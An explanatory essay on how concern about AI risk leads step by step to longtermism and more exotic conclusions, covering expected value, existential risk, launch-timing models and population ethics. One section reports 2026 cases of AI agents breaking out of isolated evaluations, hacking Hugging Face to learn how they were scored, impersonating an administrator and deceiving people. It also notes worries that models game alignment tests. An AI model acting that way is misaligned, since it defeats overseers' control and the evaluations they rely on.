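# The steps from concern about AI to fanatical and exotic conclusions

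## What is the sequence of steps, and which ideas does it rest on?

The "train to crazy town" is a nickname for a sequence of arguments about how to do good. It begins with ordinary concern for other people and leads to claims about astronomical numbers of future lives, tiny chances of vast benefits, infinite universes and simulated worlds. Worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is a common starting point. A person may first fear that advanced AI could kill people now living, then notice that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and then ask how much preventing that loss should count compared with reducing malaria or poverty today. Each step adds at least one premise. A person's or institution's stopping point can mean the last step they accept or the last one they act on, which may come earlier.

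Most of this discussion has taken place in and around effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most. The train metaphor comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She used it in a January 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, to explain a split among the foundation's staff. The longtermist side accepts a philosophical argument all the way to its conclusion. According to that argument, creating a person with a good life is roughly as valuable as saving a life, so larger happy populations are better. The largest possible populations lie in the future, above all if humanity settles space, so almost all effort should go to making sure that future remains possible. The near-termist side also cares about people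 not yet born, and funds malaria eradication partly for their sake, but it distrusts an argument that implies abandoning every other charitable goal.

Cotra pictured this as "a train going to crazy town". Near-termists get off before Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument, which holds that a spacefaring future could be so large that preventing extinction is the only thing that matters. Longtermists stay on, and "there may be further stops". Cotra had travelled some way past that point herself. One further stop was the doomsday argument, which says that anyone who finds themselves very early in history should suspect that history will be short. Another was the argument that we may live in a simulation. She reached no firm conclusion, but felt that this line of thinking had led somewhere "weirder than I am comfortable with", and she had more sympathy for people who had found the previous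 stop too weird. Her reaction contains an inference that many others have since made, from discomfort with the later steps to doubt about the earlier ones. Whether the inference is sound depends on how closely the steps are connected.

*Effective altruism's most controversial idea* (Samuel 2022), an article for the news site Vox, describes three versions of longtermism, each stronger than the last. Weak longtermists think the long-term future deserves more attention than it gets. Anyone who wants to spare later generations the effects of climate change probably agrees already. Strong longtermists think the long-term future matters more than anything else. "Galaxy-brain" longtermists add that humanity should take big risks to make sure that it has a future and that this future is utopian. The philosopher William MacAskill mostly defends the weak view in his then newly published book, *What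 We Owe the Future*. He told Samuel that he was sympathetic to the strong view but thought the third was mistaken. He worried about a technologist who sees a 5 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of a blissful utopia, and rushes ahead on those odds.

The two sequences diverge after strong longtermism. Samuel's last step requires a greater willingness to take risks, whereas Cotra's further steps come from new arguments about what kind of world we live in.

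According to *Longtermism* (Steele, 2022), MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017 for the idea that improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time". The arguments are somewhat older. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites Bostrom's work of 2003 and Nick Beckstead's of 2013 as precedents for its thesis that long-run effects are the most important feature of our most important choices.

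### Four ideas behind the steps

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks it is as likely to rain tomorrow as not has a credence of 50 percent that it will.

An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10 percent chance of saving 100 lives (and otherwise none) has an expected value of 10 lives, which beats saving 5 people for certain. The same calculation can include uncertainty about morality itself. Cotra pointed out that a foundation might give longtermism a credence of only 1 or 10 percent and still conclude that all its money should go to longtermist causes, because longtermists think so much more is at stake. Philosophers call it swamping when one consideration outweighs all the others in this way.

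An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Bostrom coined the term in 2002, according to *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), a critical history of the longtermist movement. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed a billion people would not be if the survivors could rebuild.

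Sensitivity to scale means continuing to give weight to additional good as the numbers grow, so that saving 2,000 people is far better than saving 200, not just slightly better. This innocent-sounding idea can produce lopsided results even without any appeal to the distant future. Cotra gave the example of animals, which outnumber humans so heavily, and many of which live in such bad conditions, that a near-termist who values an animal at 1 percent of a human, or even 0.001 percent, may have to spend the vast majority of the budget on them.

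### The steps in order

| Step | Premise it adds | What it would change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for people alive now | Advanced AI could kill or gravely harm people now living, and present work can lower the risk | AI safety joins disease and poverty as a cause worth funding |
| Longtermism | Future people count too, and present choices can improve their prospects | Dangers with permanent effects get more weight than their toll on the living would justify |
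| Astronomical stakes | Extra good lives add value, and the future could hold vastly more of them than the present | Reducing existential risk takes nearly all altruistic effort |
| Tiny probabilities | Expected value remains the right guide however small the probability | A minute chance of securing a vast future beats the certain rescue of many people |
| Astronomical suffering | The future could contain suffering on a scale far beyond any so far, and preventing it comes first | Effort moves from ensuring survival to averting the worst futures |
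| Infinite value | The universe, or the outcome of some choice, may contain infinite value | Expected-value sums stop ranking many options, and priorities built on them need another basis |
| Acausal influence | A choice can matter through what it reveals about other agents' choices, even where it causes nothing | People would cooperate with similar agents whom they can never contact |
| Simulation | If most beings with experiences like ours live in simulations, we probably do too | The future may be much smaller than it looks, which weakens the case for putting it first |

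Some of the premises are moral and others are empirical, so people can reject a step for different reasons. Someone may reject the step to astronomical stakes on moral grounds, because extra happy lives seem to them to add no value. Someone else may reject it on empirical grounds, because they doubt that humanity will settle space. Cotra said that her colleagues regarded space settlement as an important part of the case. If humanity merely carried on as it is, with new dangers every century, averting one danger today would do much less for later generations.

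Peter McLaughlin, in the essay *Getting on a different train*, doubts that passengers have this much freedom. He was responding to the blogger Sam Atis, who used the train for a series of increasingly hard thought experiments about utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total wellbeing. In one of them, a button gives a 51 percent chance of doubling all the value in existence and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Each press multiplies expected value by 1.02, so a strict maximiser keeps pressing. After ten presses, the expected value has risen by about 22 percent, but the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840. Atis accepted some of these conclusions but not others. McLaughlin objected that the harder cases seem to need no premise that the easier ones lacked, so there may be no way off the train before the last stop.

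He supports this with a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except perhaps total wellbeing, and we keep adding wellbeing to B. Either B eventually becomes better, in which case wellbeing outweighs everything else, or each addition counts for less and less, shrinking towards zero, in which case scale stops mattering. Cowen's argument applies to any moral theory that can rank every pair of options and gives wellbeing some weight. McLaughlin responds by denying that every pair can be ranked, a position in which he is a little over 60 percent confident. On this view, some values are not comparable, and people must then use judgement.

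The express describes one stretch of the table well, but it describes the last two rows poorly. A person who treats expected value as a guide without limits has already accepted acting on tiny probabilities, and needs only to meet a case with large enough stakes to reach a fanatical conclusion. But sensitivity to scale, however great, can't settle whether a choice can matter without causing anything, or whether the world is a simulation.

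### One line or many?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the phrase "crazy train" in his own work, but he also has the most thorough objections to it, which he set out in *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023). He said that "crazy" prejudges the ideas and suggests that one must either laugh them off or lose one's mind over them. He objected more to "train", which implies a single track with a fixed order of stops, one place to get off and one destination, and a passenger who is simply carried along. Carlsmith thinks basically none of this is true. There are many ways into these questions, and people who reject much of longtermism can still run into them. The reasoning also doesn't always lead to a clear but outrageous conclusion, since sometimes our tools for reasoning stop working. He preferred a colleague's image of a wilderness,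 where one may explore or get lost.

He also disliked the idea that a person must be at exactly one stop. He treats a strange argument as a clue that he is confused about something and should learn more, but he has to be far more convinced before he changes his life or moves resources. A person who does this can take an argument seriously for years without acting on it.

*The Last Stop on the Crazy Train*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), shows how quickly exotic conclusions multiply. It starts from a writer who ranks charities by their effects on soil nematodes, tiny worms that number about a billion per human being. Atoms might matter even more, since the Earth contains about 10<sup>50</sup> of them and at least one serious philosopher thinks they are conscious. In some religions, people can spend eternity in hell, so a non-zero credence in any of them might call for full-time evangelism.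 These conclusions compete with one another, and the essay's remedy is longtermism, on the grounds that a wiser and more powerful future civilisation will be better placed to promote whatever turns out to matter most. Commenters were unconvinced, and one, titotal, replied that on many such frameworks the existence of people does more harm than good, so a large human future would be the worst possible outcome. That reply is a serious problem for the remedy, which works only if the future civilisation is more likely to use its power well than badly.

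The steps up to strong longtermism come closest to a sequence in which each step depends on the one before. Strong longtermism requires that future people count, that the future could be enormous, and that present actions have some predictable effect on it. If the best available actions change the odds only minutely, it also requires that expected value hold for minute probabilities, a worry Greaves and MacAskill discuss in a section of their paper. If any of these requirements fails, strong longtermism is in trouble, though weak longtermism may survive. Concern about AI for the sake of people now living requires none of them. Cotra told Samuel that she had come to work on AI risk because she thought the danger was real and might arrive within decades, and that her reasons were not longtermist.

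Concern about astronomical suffering branches off from this sequence. It also rests on the belief that the future could be vast, but it doesn't require the claim that extra happy lives add value, because a person can be indifferent to creating happy people and still think it terrible to create miserable ones.

The remaining steps do not need longtermism. If the universe is infinitely large and contains infinitely many people at this moment, someone who cares only about the living, wherever they are, faces an infinite total both before and after any good deed, and simple addition cannot show that the deed improved anything. Acausal influence does not require altruism either. In the case that most persuades Carlsmith, an AI system that wants money only for itself is separated from an exact copy, and each must either take $1,000 or send the other $1 million. Because they are deterministic and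 receive identical inputs, they will choose alike, so each ends up with $1 million if they send and only $1,000 if they take. The system's choice does not cause its copy's choice, and the case involves no future generations. The simulation argument gives near-termists as much reason to worry as anyone else. In Carlsmith's version, one cannot consistently give much credence to the possibility that most beings in our apparent situation live in simulations but that one is not among them.

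Someone may also come to doubt strong longtermism because they took the later, more exotic steps seriously, rather than because they refused them. Carlsmith's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A stranger priority*, argues that infinite ethics and simulation arguments can disrupt the assumptions behind the most straightforward case for strong longtermism. If we live in a simulation, the huge future on which that case relies is less likely to happen. Carlsmith himself did not give up on the long term. In a post announcing the thesis, he wrote that there was more to say in longtermism's defence than the thesis had explored. The aim of reaching a wise and capable civilisation seemed to him to withstand these arguments better than a case based only on the welfare of future people.

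## How far does concern about AI go if only people alive now count?

The first step doesn't depend on any view about future generations. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the next few decades, the expected loss among the 8 billion people now alive is 80 million lives, more than die of all causes in a year. That makes the danger worth serious effort. It doesn't show that AI safety is the best use of the next dollar, because malaria nets also save living people, and far more reliably. It also doesn't settle whether living people should want AI to arrive later, since they stand to gain from it.

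### How likely is a catastrophe?

Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers date from 2023, and people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting it. The answers are also hard to use for estimating deaths, because they cover disempowerment, which people might survive.

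Much of the newer evidence concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

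In an earlier case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks, and imitated an administrator's username with a look-alike Cyrillic letter. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, recounts this but objects to "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, instead use human terms, describing autonomous swarms that debated, anointed leaders and sacrificed themselves. The behaviour is worrying under either description, because agents coordinated, escaped containment and deceived people to finish narrow tasks. But breaking into a website to find a marking scheme is far from trying to overpower humanity, and even further from being able to do so.

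There is some reassurance on that last point. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, claimed that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

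Reassurance of this kind becomes outdated as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much greater access, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

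The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts because of METR's work. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was now multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that level by November was below 4 percent. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within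 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

These dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest single source of evidence and warn that their modelling may contain errors. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress before. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found quantitative progress running at about 65 percent of the pace in their own *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and societies can build defences along the way. Their essay predates this year's acceleration, but faster research at an AI laboratory doesn't refute a claim about how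 quickly other organisations adopt the technology.

How likely AI is to kill people depends on both how capable AI systems become and whether people can control them. The evidence is weakest on control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and thinks even that is generous. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the alignment tests. Two people can therefore look at the same evidence and put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and 20 percent without either being obviously unreasonable.

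### What a billion dollars would have to achieve

Figures in Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism allow a direct comparison between AI safety and global health. If $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive now, at $12,500 each. The paper's benchmark for a good health charity is 0.025 lives per $100, or one life for every $4,000, so the same $1 billion would save 250,000 lives, about three times as many. To match that, the AI spending would have to lower the risk by 1 in 32,000.

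The benchmark is still reasonably accurate. In recent years GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, has usually estimated that its top recommendations save a life for between $3,000 and $5,500. To match the charity, the billion would have to cut extinction risk by 1 in 24,000 at $3,000 per life, or by 1 in 44,000 at $5,500.

A reader's credence in catastrophe enters through the share of the total risk that the money has to remove.

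| Credence that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove to match the charity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 part in 32 |
| 1 percent | 1 part in 320 |
| 5 percent | 1 part in 1,600 |
| 20 percent | 1 part in 6,400 |

The requirement looks demanding at 0.1 percent but modest at 5 percent. At 5 percent, a single technique that made advanced systems a little easier to control, or one regulation that stopped the most reckless developer, might be enough.

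But nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk, and if there are no settled methods for measuring the risk itself, there can hardly be any for measuring a change of 1 in 32,000. The estimates for health charities rest on randomised trials, so a donor who gives more weight to well-evidenced estimates will want AI projects to exceed the required reduction by a wide margin. The donor may also care about years of life. Malaria kills mostly small children, who might otherwise live another 60 years, whereas people now alive have about 40 years left on average. Counting years raises the required reduction from 1 in 32,000 to roughly 1 in 21,000. In the other direction, the example counts only extinction, but work on AI safety might also help prevent an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a billion people, which would count for an eighth as much.

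So concern for people alive now can justify putting AI first, but only if we also assume that the work achieves more than Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate.

### Public money and a lower bar

Governments usually judge a safety measure by whether it is worth its cost to their own citizens, rather than by whether the same money could save more lives elsewhere in the world. Rich countries also put a high value on each life. American agencies generally use a "value of a statistical life" of more than $10 million, which economists derive from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death.

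This changes the result by a factor of about 100. At $10 million per life for about 340 million Americans, $1 billion of federal spending is worth its cost if it lowers the risk that everyone dies by about 1 in 3.4 million. The calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations.

Shulman and Thornley use this kind of analysis in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Their main example is a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce existential risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage point. That reduction would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation. Each would cost no more than about $1.2 million, far less than the government already accepts paying to save a life through road safety or clean air. The argument depends mostly on the estimates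 of cost and risk reduction. If the package achieved a hundredth of the assumed reduction, each life saved would cost about $120 million and the case would fail.

Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving longtermism out. In their view, a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because it also implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and a democratic government cannot adopt that as policy. Cost-benefit analysis has a built-in limit, since measures fail it once they cost more than citizens' lives are worth to them. Shulman and Thornley would add what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people, which is much less than strong longtermism would require.

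The choice may not be so stark. A government can treat human extinction as worse than the sum of the deaths without impoverishing its voters to prevent it, just as governments protect historic buildings without spending everything on them. This objection doesn't change the practical conclusion, since it adds another reason to fund measures that already pass the ordinary test.

An AI safety programme that is excellent value for the American government can be poor value for a philanthropist, who could instead save a life abroad for $4,000. Someone who counts only people alive now, but counts them all equally, may therefore give their own money to a malaria charity and still want governments to spend heavily on AI safety.

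### Those who stop here

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022) that talk of distant descendants was unnecessary. If a catastrophe could come within a few decades, it threatens the reader and everyone the reader knows, and most people already want to prevent that. He thought longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would seldom disagree in practice.

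Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). Nanda argues that if someone believes AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within their lifetime, and engineered diseases at least a 0.1 percent chance, the main practical conclusions of effective altruism follow on most reasonable moral views. Nanda considers population ethics a distraction from those conclusions.

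This seems right as a reason to take AI risk seriously, but putting AI ahead of everything else also requires the premise that the work would reduce the risk enough. At Nanda's 1 percent probability of catastrophe, $1 billion spent on AI has to remove 1 part in 320 of the danger before it does more good than the same money given to a good health charity. The probability alone can't establish that it would. This premise matters less for someone choosing a career than for someone choosing a charity, because a talented machine-learning researcher may be able to do far more about AI than about malaria.

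Some projects also lose nearly all their value if future people don't count. If a disaster killed everyone except 10,000 people in a refuge, the refuge would have improved each living person's chance of survival by about 1 in 800,000. A longtermist would value it far more, because it might save the whole human future. Preventing the disaster appeals both to longtermists and to people who count only the living. Most AI safety work aims at prevention, so Alexander's "seldom" is fair about which projects to choose, but it is much less convincing about how fast AI should arrive.

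### Would living people want AI to wait?

Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for someone who cares about all future generations, a ten-year delay is worth accepting for even a slight reduction in extinction risk. Delay is much worse for people alive now if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would cure disease and ageing, because many of them will die before it can save them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the consequences for existing people only. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average. If successful AI held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, would then lengthen the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than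 40, that is, if *x* is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

That model allows only two options, launching now or never. A more useful one lets safety research reduce the risk over time and asks how long to wait. Write *m*<sub>0</sub> for the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), *m*<sub>1</sub> for the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400) and *r* for the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. Each year of waiting removes some of that risk but loses some people to ordinary causes. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

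(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

and in the model that is the moment to launch, whatever the risk was at the start. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch points follow from its formula.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if risk starts at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
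| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the top row, safety research barely advances, so waiting does almost nothing for people alive now. Their best choice in the model is to accept a 50 percent chance of death now rather than wait. A longtermist facing the same slow progress would want to wait for centuries.

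Several of the model's assumptions favour launching sooner. It gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom's own figure of about 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 1 person in 130. With this lower rate, the launch point in the 10 percent row drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The correction shrinks over longer delays, as today's population ages, but it considerably reduces the number of deaths expected in the first few years of waiting.

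The basic model also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one, although few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom's later versions account for this reluctance and for impatience. Discounting future years at 3 percent changes the answer from "launch now" to "never" for someone who puts the initial risk at 50 percent and expects no safety progress. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the answer changes back to "launch now". Conclusions that change this easily are a poor guide to policy, and Bostrom says the analysis supports no particular policy on its own.

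A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as an interest of living people. Many of them want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue, and would refuse a gamble with everyone's life even if it raised their own life expectancy. Bostrom thinks family ties roughly cancel out, since the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their parents. But that argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue. Someone who gives that wish weight because living people have it is already partway to caring about the future. The model also treats death as the worst outcome, though a misused or misaligned AI might leave people alive in conditions worse than death.

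People alive now also have different interests. A dying 80-year-old has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories do, makes the best launch date even earlier.

Even so, the paper does not argue for racing ahead. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He would prefer the leading developer to pause voluntarily, using up its lead, because a government ban might push the work into military programmes or become permanent. It is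 unclear whether competing companies would hold back. ABC News, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown.

Lifland and colleagues want the pause to come sooner. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their best researchers, and that a misaligned one used to improve itself would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. People can agree with them without being longtermists, because the late pause is worthwhile only if developers can keep a dangerous system confined while they study it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

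## What does longtermism add to that concern?

The calculations so far have counted only people alive now. Longtermism also counts everyone who might live later. Its premises are that these people matter as much as we do, that there may be very many of them, and that we can predictably improve their prospects. In *Save the Children's Children*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Baggini wrote that these claims may seem "boringly obvious" but have implications that are far from obvious.

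Most people already accept some version of the claim that future people matter. Suppose a hiker drops a bottle on a forest path and leaves the broken glass there, and ten years later an eight-year-old cuts herself on it. The fact that she wasn't born when the bottle broke hardly excuses the hiker. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares saving one person from torture in ten years with saving two people from torture in a hundred years, and saving the two seems clearly better. Economists have a good reason to prefer a pound today to a pound in ten years, because we expect to be richer by then and each pound will matter less, but pain doesn't become less important in that way.

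These cases are about helping or not harming people who will exist. They don't show that it would be a loss if those people never existed, a claim that some longtermist arguments depend on.

The number of future people could be very large. Even a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people per century, gives an expected 100 trillion people.

It is harder to show that we can predictably help future people. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) examines the worry that far-future effects are so unpredictable that the expected value of our actions still depends mostly on near-term considerations. Greaves and colleagues respond with the analogy of a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls back and forth but stays in the hole if it drops in. They call such a condition a persistent state. Human extinction is one. Rule by AI systems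 with particular values might be another, since such systems could have great influence and copy themselves onto new hardware indefinitely. Changing the odds of entering a persistent state has a foreseeable effect on the distant future, even if we can't predict the details.

MacAskill's example is the abolition of slavery, which he traces to a handful of Quakers. In *Book Review*, a response to MacAskill's book, Alexander (2022) agrees that the campaigners ended slavery sooner but isn't sure that it would still exist without them. If it would have ended by 1950 anyway, they did immense good for several generations but did not change the long-run future. The case for shaping the distant future through AI likewise depends on a forecast that early decisions about AI will be hard to reverse.

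### A key priority or the most important one?

*Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) still defines longtermism in the modest way, as one key moral priority among others. Someone who accepts this thesis can give a tenth of their donations to preventing catastrophes and the rest to a malaria charity.

In the version of strong longtermism that Greaves and colleagues defend, the value of our actions depends primarily on what happens more than a century from now, and near-term effects matter mainly for what they lead to. They assume that £1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If 100 trillion future people count, saving a life costs £1, against $12,500 when only living people counted. They put the best near-term charities at about £2,500 per life. Counting future people moves AI safety from about three times worse than a health charity to 2,500 times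 better, with no new evidence that the money would reduce the risk.

People can also disagree about how many decisions longtermism affects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) distinguishes a minimal version, which concerns a few risks and a few decisions, from an expansive version, on which the far future settles nearly every decision. A foundation could apply the minimal version to its next grant without its staff applying the expansive version to their private lives.

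An action can have the best effects without being a duty. You need not ruin your clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but you must wade in if the child is drowning. Greaves and colleagues think longtermist work resembles the rescue, because it does far more good than the alternatives and requires little personal sacrifice. Thornley's *Summary* of the longer paper by Greaves and MacAskill includes the further condition that the action must not violate any serious moral constraint. The argument therefore does not justify harming people now for the sake of the future.

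### Extinction against a catastrophe that kills 99 percent

How bad extinction is depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with creating people. On the total view, each additional good life makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, what matters is making people better off, and we have no duty to create additional happy people.

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference by comparing peace, a war that kills most of humanity and a war that kills everyone. The table applies his comparison to today's population. It assumes an expected 100 trillion future people if there is no catastrophe, and a 90 percent chance that the survivors of a lesser catastrophe eventually restore that future.

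| Catastrophe | Deaths among people alive now | Future lives lost in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent of people die | 7.92 billion | 10 trillion |
| Everyone dies | 8 billion | 100 trillion |

If only the deaths count, extinction is about 1 percent worse than the lesser catastrophe. On the total view, it is ten times worse.

Parfit thought that the last 1 percent of deaths, which would cause extinction, would be a larger loss than the first 99 percent. In this example, even someone who accepts the total view should agree only if the survivors are more likely than not to rebuild. MacAskill is fairly optimistic that they would. Parts of Hiroshima had power again within a day of the bomb, and survivors of a global catastrophe would inherit highly productive crops. He worries most that they would have to industrialise again after we had used up most of the easily mined coal.

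The philosopher Kieran Setiya rejects the ranking. According to City Journal, he argued in a Boston Review essay that it is natural to think of wiping out 99 percent of humanity as almost as bad as extinction. In a later talk for Long Now Boston, he proposed caring about "the continuation of the human story" rather than the number of lives in it. He said people have unfinished business, including injustice, ignorance and unused creativity.

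On this view, extinction is a distinct loss, but the loss doesn't grow a thousandfold if the future could have held a thousand times as many people. Setiya can therefore support work against extinction without accepting that it outweighs everything else. But he has no way to say how many present lives humanity's continuation is worth, and a government with a fixed budget would need at least a rough answer.

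### Which aims survive on a person-affecting view?

The case for an asteroid shield is much weaker if only people alive today count. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that $20 billion would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century. The shield would cost $400 per life saved if we count 100 trillion future people, but $5 million if we count only the 8 billion present people, of whom it would save 4,000 in expectation. The case for work on extinction from AI weakens less, because the risk is so much larger.

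Other aims depend much less on how many people will live. If AI systems will govern people for centuries, it matters what values those systems have, and a damaged climate matters in the same way. Greaves and colleagues conclude that people with person-affecting views should still be strong longtermists, but should work to make the future good rather than long.

But the identity of almost everyone in the distant future depends on what we do now. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, describes stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, some of them conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. An international agreement on AI would disrupt the timing of far more people's lives, so within a few generations nearly everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. A "narrow" person-affecting view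 counts only gains and losses to particular individuals, so on that view replacing a tolerable future with an excellent one does not benefit these people. A "wide" view compares how well off people are in each future, even if they are different people. A person-affecting view generally has to be wide to support steering AI towards a better future, though preventing lives so bad that they are not worth living can matter on either version.

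Thornley thinks both narrow and wide person-affecting views fail. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* presents cases in which narrow views give implausible verdicts and other cases that are a problem for wide ones. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines people who split in two and argues that person-affecting views either face versions of their rivals' problems or are not very person-affecting. Defenders of these views can accept some odd verdicts about imaginary cases, as defenders of every theory in this field have to.

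MacAskill has a more everyday argument that creating a happy person is good. It would be wrong to have a child who will suffer constantly from a terrible illness. If the illness were made gradually milder, having the child would at some point be exactly neutral. Having a healthy child is better than having that child, so it must be better than neutral. The argument assumes that having no child can be ranked precisely against having either child. A person-affecting theorist can deny this, just as McLaughlin denied that every pair of options can be ranked.

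### The repugnant conclusion

People who accept that happy lives add value face a different problem. Parfit showed that, on the total view, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

In his review, Alexander reaches the repugnant conclusion by steps. He starts with 5 billion people at happiness 100, the maximum, and adds another 5 billion at 80 without making anyone worse off. He then shares happiness equally and raises the average a little, so that all 10 billion are at 95. Each change looks like an improvement, and repeating the two steps eventually produces an enormous population with happiness just above zero. Alexander stops at a trillion people with happiness of 0.01, but their total happiness is only 10 billion, against 500 billion in the original world.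 There would have to be more than 50 trillion of them for their world to be better on the total view.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to subtract a critical level from each life's happiness before adding up the total. If the level is 10, adding twenty people at happiness 1 makes the world worse by 180. Adding one person in torment, at −100, makes it worse by only 110, so on this theory adding the tormented person is better. Using average happiness instead also has bad implications, since adding people at −90 to a hell where everyone is at −100 raises the average.

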